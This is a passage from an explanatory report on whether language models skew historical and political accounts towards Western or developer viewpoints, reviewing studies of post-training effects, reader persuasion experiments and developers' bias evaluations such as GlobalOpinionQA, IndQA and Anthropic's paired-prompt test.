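A test of English dialects is easier to interpret. The models read transcripts of a guessing game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers and had to name the secret word. Before post-training, they did almost equally badly on all three dialects, with a gap of about one percentage point. Post-training generally improved their scores, but American English gained the most, and the gap grew to 17.1 points. Most of the change came from training on example answers, and much less from later tuning on preferences. Choosing different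 raters might therefore reduce the gap less than choosing different examples.

Ryan and colleagues also examined a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during post-training. It rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. But the model trained on those scores did not seem to acquire the bias, so bias in one part of post-training does not necessarily carry over to the resulting model.

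Those models date from 2023. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) made a similar comparison of eight mostly newer families, including Llama, Mistral and the Chinese Qwen. It asked for the best solution to climate change in 64 different wordings, collected 50 answers to each, and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. For example, one version of Google's Gemma 2 called for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level" before post-training and recommended renewables and carbon capture afterwards.

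Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this overstates the change. The figure is an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of answers that mention the topic before the change and $p_1$ is the share afterwards. If 20% of answers mentioned renewables at first, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the paper's figure of 44.7 gives 11.2, or a share of 92%, so the topic would appear about 4.6 times as often. The 44.7 also includes an effect of model size, because it compares large finished models with smaller ones that had no post-training.

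McKenna and Tshuma infer that chatbots omit African critics of development because the corpus seldom mentions them. Peter and colleagues' results still suggest another possibility, that a model may offer structural criticism of the economy after pretraining and mostly stop doing so after post-training. In answers about poverty, post-training likewise promoted job retraining and universal basic income and suppressed proposals to reform how landlords operate. Neither subject is history, and a request for the "best" solution invites a narrow answer. But anyone could ask an open model McKenna and Tshuma's four questions before and after post-training and check whether Rodney's theory disappears.

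### Do models share their developers' politics?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Each model described 3,991 political figures in whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive each description was. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the model is asked only for a description, with no sign that anyone is looking for opinions.

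Ratings varied with the language of the question and the region where the company was based. Among the regions, models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. To illustrate the combined effect of language and region, the researchers compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

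American models also differed from one another in English. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality, minorities and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. All these companies have access to much the same English-language web, so their choices about filtering and post-training probably explain some of the differences.

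The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Buyl and colleagues did not survey the people who built the models, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. Models from different regions also differed in other ways. For instance, the two from Arab countries were much smaller than most of the others. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the variation may come from the ratings rather than the descriptions.

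A direct comparison by Waight and colleagues agrees with Buyl's results. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. This difference was more consistent than the one they found between asking any one American model in Chinese and in English. Chinese developers must follow Chinese content rules, so the cause could be regulation rather than anyone's personal ideology. The Qwen models' self-expressive answers on the cultural map suggest that a developer's nationality matters less on other subjects.

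### Which cause fits which problem?

Different kinds of skew probably have different causes. When a model cannot name a single garment from a culture, the most likely reason is that its training text contains too little about that culture, because models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Better human ratings in later training cannot supply the contents of a provincial newspaper that nobody digitised.

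The cause is different when a model leaves out an account that it can give if asked, as Waddington found with Indigenous forestry. The account may be so rare in the training text that other continuations are more probable, and post-training appears to make such omissions more common. Adding more text of this kind might help, as might using different examples in post-training.

When a model gives different accounts in Chinese and English, the text available in each language is a likely cause. The Llama experiment shows that such text can have this effect. The developer's decisions better explain refusals and answers about a government's current disputes. DeepSeek-R1 and Perplexity's modified version share a corpus, so the differences between them are consistent with this explanation.

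### The experiment that would settle it

Waight and colleagues say the ideal test would be to change a large model's training data and measure the effect on its answers. They did not attempt it, because training many models from scratch on different mixtures is "prohibitively expensive". To test historical narratives this way, researchers would need to train models of the same size and design on the same amount of text, varying only whose writing they learned from. They would then give the models the same post-training and ask them the same questions about the past. None of the studies above ran such a test.

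If one training corpus contained American historians in English and another contained Brazilian historians in Portuguese, a difference in the models' answers could come from the historians' standpoint or their language. A third corpus with the Brazilian work translated into English would separate the two, if the translation preserved the argument. Smaller models would make the experiment affordable, but they might write history too poorly for the comparison to mean much.

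The experiment should also vary post-training, because the two stages may depend on each other. Suppose researchers trained models on two corpora, tuned each model on examples and ratings from either Americans or Brazilians, and counted the answers about abolition that mention the people who escaped from the plantations. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Corpus | American post-training | Brazilian post-training |
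|---|---|---|
| Mostly American text | 20% | 25% |
| Much more Brazilian text | 25% | 70% |

Changing either the corpus or the post-training alone adds five points here, but changing both adds 50. A developer who tried only one of these changes would wrongly conclude that it hardly mattered.

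## Do models' accounts of history change what readers think?

Researchers can test whether a slanted account changes what readers think by giving similar people different accounts of the same event and comparing their opinions afterwards.

### Four accounts of two protests

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 Americans, a sample that resembled the US population. Everyone read about two events. The first was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The second was in 1968, when student groups called the Third World Liberation Front demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, which led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

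The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of summary. One kind came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it survey answers typical of that side. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, readers answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events. They measured the size of each effect with Cohen's d:

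$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{Wikipedia}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average opinion and $s$ is the standard deviation of opinions within the groups. The table's last column converts d into the chance that a random reader of that version is more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia, assuming opinions follow a bell curve.

| Summary | Average opinion | Cohen's d | Chance of being more liberal than a Wikipedia reader (%) |
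|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | 50 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | 46 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant but small. The default summaries raised the average by 0.1 points, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is, because both averages are about halfway between "moderate" (3) and "somewhat liberal" (4).

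The default effect is also the least certain of the three. When the researchers analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, it was not significant in any group. This is partly because each group was smaller than the full sample. If the three were equal in size, a true effect of 0.14 would be significant in any given group only about a quarter of the time. But a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. The liberal summaries, by contrast, shifted all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative summaries clearly shifted only conservatives.

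The study had nearly 2,000 readers but only eight summaries, so it measures the effect of those texts much better than the effect of GPT-4o's summaries in general. Shu and colleagues partly addressed this by having the model describe many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. The model's default summaries again tended to have a liberal framing, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

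### What this means for the critics

The experiment supports an important part of the critics' case. All eight texts were factually accurate, so the results suggest that a summary can shift opinion without containing any errors. McKenna and Tshuma's argument depends on this possibility, because they say the harm lies in what an answer emphasises and omits.

The study does not show that models spread a Western view of the past, because both events were American and the scale ran from conservative to liberal in the American sense. Each person read about each event once and answered immediately, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The comparison with Wikipedia also cannot show which text was closer to a fair account, because Wikipedia has its own framing. Historians' accounts might have moved readers further in the liberal direction, or back in the conservative direction.

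The default effect made readers more sympathetic to strikes and to teaching for social justice, which is evidence against the view that models always marginalise dissent. The students of 1968 wanted much the same thing as today's critics of Western curricula. But these dissenters are well documented, since they won and their successors have spent decades writing about them in English. We can infer little from this result about people like Melo's mother, who left no such literature for a model to learn from.

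### Easier to remember

*Generating the Past*, an earlier paper by the same team (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), tested instead how many facts people remember from AI summaries. In the first experiment, 193 Americans read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a text by labour historians at the University of Washington. Those who read the AI version answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). Leaving out ties, a random reader of the AI version would outscore a random reader of the historians' text about 63% of the time.

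That comparison favoured the AI because the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and told it to include the answers. In a second experiment, they chose questions that readers could answer from any of the texts, and the AI advantage over Wikipedia was again 0.48. Telling readers that a machine had written the summary made no significant difference. Nearly every demographic group benefited, though the result for Black readers was inconclusive. Karell and colleagues suspect the AI texts worked better because they were easier to read, with shorter sentences.

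The second experiment appears to be the one Shu and colleagues analysed, with 1,912 people, the same two events and the same four versions, so the papers don't provide independent evidence. Together, though, they suggest that readers of the default summaries may have become more sympathetic to the strikers because they took in more of what happened, rather than because of any slant. This cannot be the full explanation, since readers of the conservative summaries remembered at least as much but became less sympathetic.

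Better recall is a benefit, and it probably matters more to most readers than a tenth of a point on an opinion scale. But the tests covered only facts in the summaries. A reader could remember everything in a clear account of Princess Isabel's reign and still not know that enslaved people had walked off the plantations, if the account left that out.

### Do readers allow for the source?

People might protect themselves by discounting an account from a foreign or partisan source. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether nationality matters by labelling a model American or Chinese. Attitudes moved considerably after a conversation with a model (d = 0.59), and by about the same amount under either label. The test could rule out only a difference of 0.28 or more, so it might have missed a modest amount of discounting.

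People may make more allowance for a source's bias when the source is very unusual. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants talked with a model with no information from after 1930. Afterwards they rated the people of a century ago less positively, while their ratings of people today did not change. They seem to have treated the model's answers as evidence about the people of that time rather than adopting the views of 1930. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether training text changes beliefs about the past. Users of an ordinary chatbot get no comparable reminder of who wrote its training text.

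Users rarely ask a chatbot to support its answers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. In conversations about politics, users asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. They may have checked some answers elsewhere, which these records would not show. But in 80% of the cases where they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held.

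Prior knowledge seems to help readers more than suspicion does. In *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom*, postgraduates compared AI-written essays with their assigned reading and noticed that the essays outlined each topic but missed some of its nuances. Most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar war have not done similar reading. Only 20% of survey respondents found generative AI useful for learning directly about the past, though they all came from a single class.

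### Readers outside the West

No published experiment appears to have tested how AI accounts of national or colonial history affect readers outside the West. The most closely related studies suggest that results from Western readers may not apply to them. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) had 316 Americans and 289 Latin Americans discuss issues such as abortion with chatbots. The conversations increased empathy for other cultures among the Americans but not among the Latin Americans.

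*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tested chatbots in Britain and then in Kenya, where the conversations did not change the 250 participants' perceptions of refugees. The Kenyans had much more contact with refugees than the British, so they may have had firmer opinions. Karell made a similar point about history in an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026). His team deliberately chose little-known events, and he would have expected no effect for the attacks of September 11.

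If familiarity is what protects readers, a lopsided account of Brazilian abolition should influence Americans more than Brazilians. The greater risk for Brazilians would be the parts of their own history that schools neglect. An experiment could test this with two events, abolition and the much less famous strike of Black porters in Salvador in 1857. Readers in Brazil and the United States would each see one of four accounts in their own language:

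- a passage from a Brazilian school textbook
- a model's default answer to a question in English
- its default answer to the same question in Portuguese
- an answer that gives the enslaved people or the strikers as much space as the authorities

Translating the English answer into Portuguese for the Brazilians would separate the effect of the account from that of the language. Each group should see dozens of different answers, so that the result does not depend on one text. Afterwards, readers would say who was responsible for the events, whom they remembered, and whether they thought historians disagreed. They would answer the same questions a week later, as participants did in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a chatbot experiment with about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Detecting an effect of 0.14 four times out of five would require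 about 800 readers per group, compared with about 480 in Shu and colleagues' study.

The textbook group is the most important comparison. If Brazilians who read the textbook credit the princess as often as those who read the model's answer, the model has repeated a one-sided story but has not changed what readers would otherwise believe.

### How many people ask about the past?

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so a model's account also reaches people who never open a chatbot.

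Such summaries can influence opinion too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a study in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages about four debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its stance, compared with those who saw none. Their familiarity with the issue and trust in AI affected how far they moved.

The share of chatbot use that concerns history is hard to find because most studies put history in a broader category. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages is a request for information. *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* (Fishkin, 2026), a marketing firm's analysis of American users, puts schoolwork at 7.6% of use and "information and entertainment" at 14.0%. The two categories together give a rough ceiling of 22% for history, but the true share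 must be far lower because they also include topics such as algebra, sports scores and astrology. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 300 regular users and grouped history with politics. It found that 60% of these users preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information.

Use looks similar in some poorer countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who do paid online tasks. About 22% of these sought information and about a fifth were coursework, mostly in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. So history is probably a small part of what people ask about, but ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. If 1% of them had asked about the past in a given week, that would have been 7 million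 people.

### Do small effects add up?

Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. He told Dolan that this would need further research. One version of the argument is about the same person reading many answers, and the other is about many people reading them.

For a single person, the outcome depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each reading shifts an opinion by $s$, and a fraction $r$ of any earlier shift survives until the next reading. After $n$ readings, the total shift is

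$$S_n = s\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = s\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If $s$ is 0.1, the default effect, and half the accumulated shift remains by the next summary, the total never exceeds 0.2 points, however much the person reads. If nine-tenths remains, the total approaches one point, the distance from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal". Shu and colleagues questioned people only once, immediately after reading, so nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. The formula also assumes that the tenth summary is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely.

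For their effects to add up, the readings must also push the same opinion in the same direction. A summary of the Seattle strike may affect someone's view of strikes, but a summary of the partition of India will hardly add to that effect. If 60% of the summaries on a subject lean one way and 40% lean equally far the other way, the average push is 0.02, compared with 0.1 if they all leaned the same way. Some AI summaries are even less politically biased than their sources, as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) found across 41,331 summaries of news articles. But those tools were condensing a text they had been given, which is a different task from recounting history from training data.

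The average shift does not grow with the number of readers. If 10 million people each move by 0.1 points, the average is still 0.1. Scale matters because the readers may all move in the same direction. When people learn history from thousands of teachers and books, many of the slants cancel out, but a lean shared by a few popular models does not. The shift can change what a society believes only if it lasts and the models replace sources that leaned less or offered a wider range of claims, as web search did in Wright and colleagues' comparison.

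Even if all this holds, millions of conversations with models could leave each country's readers more convinced of the account that already prevails in their language, rather than spread a Western view of the past. This is because models' answers vary with the language of the question.

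## How do developers test for cultural skew?

Outside researchers have produced most of the evidence, but the companies that build models also test them and publish some of the results. Some of their tests compare the opinions a model expresses with those of a country's people. Others measure its knowledge of a culture, or check whether it treats rival political camps alike or follows the company's rules on contested subjects.

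### Comparing a model's opinions with a country's

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, set out an early method from Anthropic. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, the collection that Khan and colleagues later used to study how a question's format changes the answer. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of attitudes around the world and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and the share of people in each country who chose it. They then scored the match between the model and the country:

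$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i \log_2\frac{c_i}{m_i}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $i$, $c_i$ is the country's share for that option, and $m_i$ is the average of the two. The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two sets of answers are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. A perfect match therefore has a similarity score of 1.

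Suppose a model's answers split 80/20 between two options and a country's split 50/50. The average is 65/35, the two sums come to 0.078 and 0.068, and half their total is 0.073. The square root of that is 0.27, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.73.

The score depends on how opinion is divided as well as on which answer is most popular. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two options, the model would score about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia. It favoured the same answer as most Americans but matched Americans poorly because it gave the minority's answer almost no probability. This makes the method fairer to dissenters than one that compares only the most popular answers, although a national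 percentage still hides differences between regions or ethnic groups.

Durmus and colleagues tested one model and found that its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak these languages.

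Naming a country had a larger effect, but sometimes produced a caricature. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, compared with 0.8% for the model. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model's figure rose to 73.9%. Its figure for "morally acceptable" was 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer.

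Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, even though most of the raters were North American. Ryan and colleagues did find a shift after post-training in other models, so the effect may depend on the model or the questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a later account of how the company tests for bias, concentrates on American politics. It uses a different method from GlobalOpinionQA, which it does not mention.

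### An exam full of American questions

Developers often cite scores on translated exams as evidence that a model works well in languages such as Bengali or Swahili. The usual exam is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 57-subject multiple-choice test compiled from English sources. OpenAI and Meta are among the developers that have tested models on translations of it.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the Canadian company Cohere, audited the original questions. About 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of them, 50 from each subject, and at least three people checked each question. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers thought answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

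They put 28% of the questions in this group. The culture labels were 86.5% Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. The region labels were 64.5% North American and 20.4% European. Nearly three-quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. The instructions for one subject require the model to apply American moral standards.

The paper's introduction describes all 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, but judging by the labels, the Western share is closer to 24%. The reviewers also took the same number of questions from every subject, even though some subjects have many more questions than others, so the figure for the whole exam may differ.

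A model can improve its score on the Yoruba translation of the exam by learning more about American law, so a high score is not evidence that it knows anything about Yoruba history. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for the translated exam could build its cultural assumptions into their models.

They also compared the rankings of 14 models on each group of questions with their rankings on the full reviewed set. On average across languages, the culturally sensitive questions produced 5.7 changes of rank and the rest produced 3.4. They attribute the difference to cultural knowledge, but there are other possible reasons. The sensitive group is less than half the size of the other, so chance affects it more. It is also 55.8% humanities, while the other group is 45% science and mathematics, and some models may be better at science.

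### Questions written by Indian experts

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) notes that the best models' scores now cluster near the top of the translated MMLU exam, and that most existing tests miss context, culture and history. IndQA is the company's alternative for India, ChatGPT's second-largest market. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), and covers ten areas, including history.

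OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including a historian of Bengal and a Tamil poet who campaigns for caste equity. For each test question, an expert wrote an ideal answer and a list of what a good answer should include or avoid, with points assigned to each item. A model checks each answer against the list, and the score is the share of available points that the answer earns.

This method can detect omissions. For example, a hypothetical list for a question about the causes of the Bengal famine of 1943 might give five points for explaining how wartime inflation made rice too expensive for the poor, three for the colonial government's removal of boats and rice stocks, and two for the cyclone of October 1942. An answer that discussed only the cyclone would score 20%, even if every sentence in it were true.

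The technology site Parameter reports that even GPT-5 scored below 40% on IndQA. The score is low partly because OpenAI tested every draft question on its own strongest models and kept only the ones that most of those models failed. It is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would get ordinary questions about India wrong. OpenAI points out that this selection may also put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models.

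IndQA has a more basic limitation as a test of cultural skew, because it has no Western counterpart. A model that scored 35% on its questions might do just as badly on equally hard ones about American culture. OpenAI intends to use IndQA mainly to track its own models' progress over time, which doesn't require a Western comparison.

### Democrats and Republicans

Anthropic has reported an assessment of political bias for each of its models since February 2025. In November 2025 it published an automated version, which other developers can use. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political positions. For example, one prompt may be about Democratic healthcare policy and the other about Republican healthcare policy.

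Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. For example, three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Separate measures record refusals and whether the model mentions opposing views. The table shows the main score for six models and whether Anthropic tested each one with its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation.

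| Model | Developer | Even-handedness (%) | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97 | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66 | Yes |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards Claude, because its system prompt included recently added instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions, though Gemini still came first.

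Claude was also grading its own answers. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two judges agreed on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. The agreement suggests that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on similar text could overlook the same problems.

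Anthropic acknowledges that the test mainly covers current American politics and does not assess performance in international contexts. Two answers can be balanced between the parties and still share an American standpoint. For instance, a model could write a Democratic and a Republican account of the Vietnam War with equal care, and both could be almost entirely about Americans.

The method would also need changes before anyone used it on disputed history, because the judge looks for equally strong evidence on both sides. That would suit a pair of prompts about whether the events of 1922 in Asia Minor were a catastrophe or a victory, but it would reward false balance in a pair about the size of the Kyshtym accident.

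### OpenAI's rules for contested subjects

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to describe significant views fairly, make the strongest case for each, and give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It also forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, which can include selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints. It is unclear whether this covers unintended omissions, the kind McKenna and Tshuma describe.

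Like Wikipedia's rule on proportion, this rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Rodney's theory might deserve several paragraphs in a model's answer if the views of African historians count, but one sentence if only those of mainstream development economists do.

OpenAI's position on refusals is close to that of many critics. It tells models never to avoid a subject just because it is controversial, arguing that silence "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". For example, if a user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square, the approved answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and mentions China's censorship. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and a pleasant description of the square's monuments and parades that omits 1989.

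One example from OpenAI shows how hard it is to write rules about cultural context without a standpoint. OpenAI asks models to give proper cultural context for "less mainstream" traditions and institutions, and includes an example about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer is respectful and also mentions criticism on human rights grounds. But in many Afghan communities a jirga is the mainstream institution, so "less mainstream" seems to assume a reader somewhere else.

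In the second example, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer is an unqualified yes. OpenAI rejects an answer that brings up the nation's unfinished work and its marginalised communities, because it implies that there is a correct way to celebrate. Rejecting that answer is reasonable when the user wants reassurance, but a model that applied the same lesson to a question about the holiday's history would leave out the dissenters.

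OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only an explicit instruction should change a model's default objectivity, so that users can see when its factual stance shifts. A user who asks a question in Chinese has not instructed the model to favour the Chinese government, so by this standard the difference Waight and colleagues found between GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese and English looks like a fault, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

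### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and now publishes a test of how close they are. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six OpenAI models with 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The older models were at a slight disadvantage because OpenAI had changed some of the rules since training them.

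The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, too few to show how well a model handles non-Western history. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Passing also means only that an answer fits OpenAI's rules. If "level of acceptance" favours Western scholarship, an answer that leaves out Rodney could pass.

*SpecEval* (2025), a similar check run by outsiders, used 2,360 prompts to audit 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules in 84% of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in 79%. OpenAI's models tended to do better than Anthropic's at presenting varied political opinions, although GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

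OpenAI tested whether the public agrees with the rules in its Model Spec by comparing people's preferences among answers with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking made using the Spec. The two matched about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Testing an account of the past

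The table shows how a model could do well on each kind of test and still describe the end of slavery in Brazil only from the monarchy's point of view.

| What the test measures | Example | How the model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Language skill | Translated MMLU | It answers questions about American law in fluent Portuguese |
| Opinions | GlobalOpinionQA | It matches Brazilians' views on religion and the economy |
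| Partisan balance | Anthropic's paired prompts | It argues equally well for either side when a user names one |
| Cultural knowledge | Questions like IndQA's | It knows the laws and dates, and the marking list has no points for the escapes |

The last of these is the easiest to fix, because an expert can add the escapes to the list. But someone must decide what goes on the list. IndQA's experts revised their questions until their reviewers approved them, which works well for a subject like temple architecture. On a subject that divides Indian historians, such as Mughal rule, a single ideal answer could make one school's view the standard and mark the others wrong. Two lists from historians who disagree would be more informative, because a tester could see whose account the model's answer resembled.

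### Who chooses what to test?

Critics argue that developers' priorities are themselves Western. Chandran (2026) made this case in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, for the news outlet Rest of World. According to *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), Jordan News' summary of her report, the big companies have large safety teams, but people in rich countries largely set the standards for evaluating models and so miss problems that arise elsewhere.

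Her most striking examples concern Tigrinya, a language spoken by about 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", according to passages from her report quoted in the blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that safety evaluations rarely catch such failures because they seldom include the affected languages.

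These are failures of language skill, and the quoted passages don't identify the translation system, so they are not evidence that American chatbots distort Eritrean history. Elizabeth Orembo, a fellow at the think tank Research ICT Africa, made a point more relevant to history when she told Chandran that the central issue is who gets to define a safety problem. She said companies concentrate on risks such as deception and cyberattacks and pay much less attention to discrimination, exclusion and language failures.

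The tests for bias partly support her argument. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts about mainly American politics, a subject on which the company faces strong pressure at home. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". No African government has comparable influence over an American developer. IndQA is a counterexample, because OpenAI built it for users outside the West and let Indian experts decide what a good answer contains. But India has a very large number of ChatGPT users, and a company has much less commercial reason to build a similar test for Tigrinya speakers.

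The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that there is clear evidence of cultural blind spots. It cites an exercise organised by Singapore's government, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to draw out stereotypes in their own languages and succeeded more than 1,000 times. However, the paper is about weapons and cyberattacks, and mentions stereotypes only as background.

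At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies also agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). If the usage data covers the subjects people ask about, it could show which countries' histories they look up most and in which languages, and so where a test of historical accounts would be most useful. More translated exams would do little to address Orembo's concern, because someone else would still have chosen the questions.

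## What reduces the skew, and what does it cost?

Users can reword their questions, and developers can change the text they give a model before it answers, how they tune it, or the text they train it on. Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on survey answers and general knowledge, and rarely on accounts of history.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country. After placing five GPT models on the cultural map, Tao and colleagues repeated the questions, telling the models to answer as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to real opinion for 71% to 81% of the places. On the map, GPT-4o's average distance from a country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from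 Finland, whose values its default answers had matched almost exactly, rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

Newer models respond less to the user's nationality than to the way the question is put. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They scored each type of prompt by how far it moved the model towards local opinion:

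$$\text{alignment} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

Here $H$ is the spread of real answers in the country, $B$ is the model's answer in English with no country named, and $R$ is its answer to the new prompt. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, and a positive score means the prompt helped.

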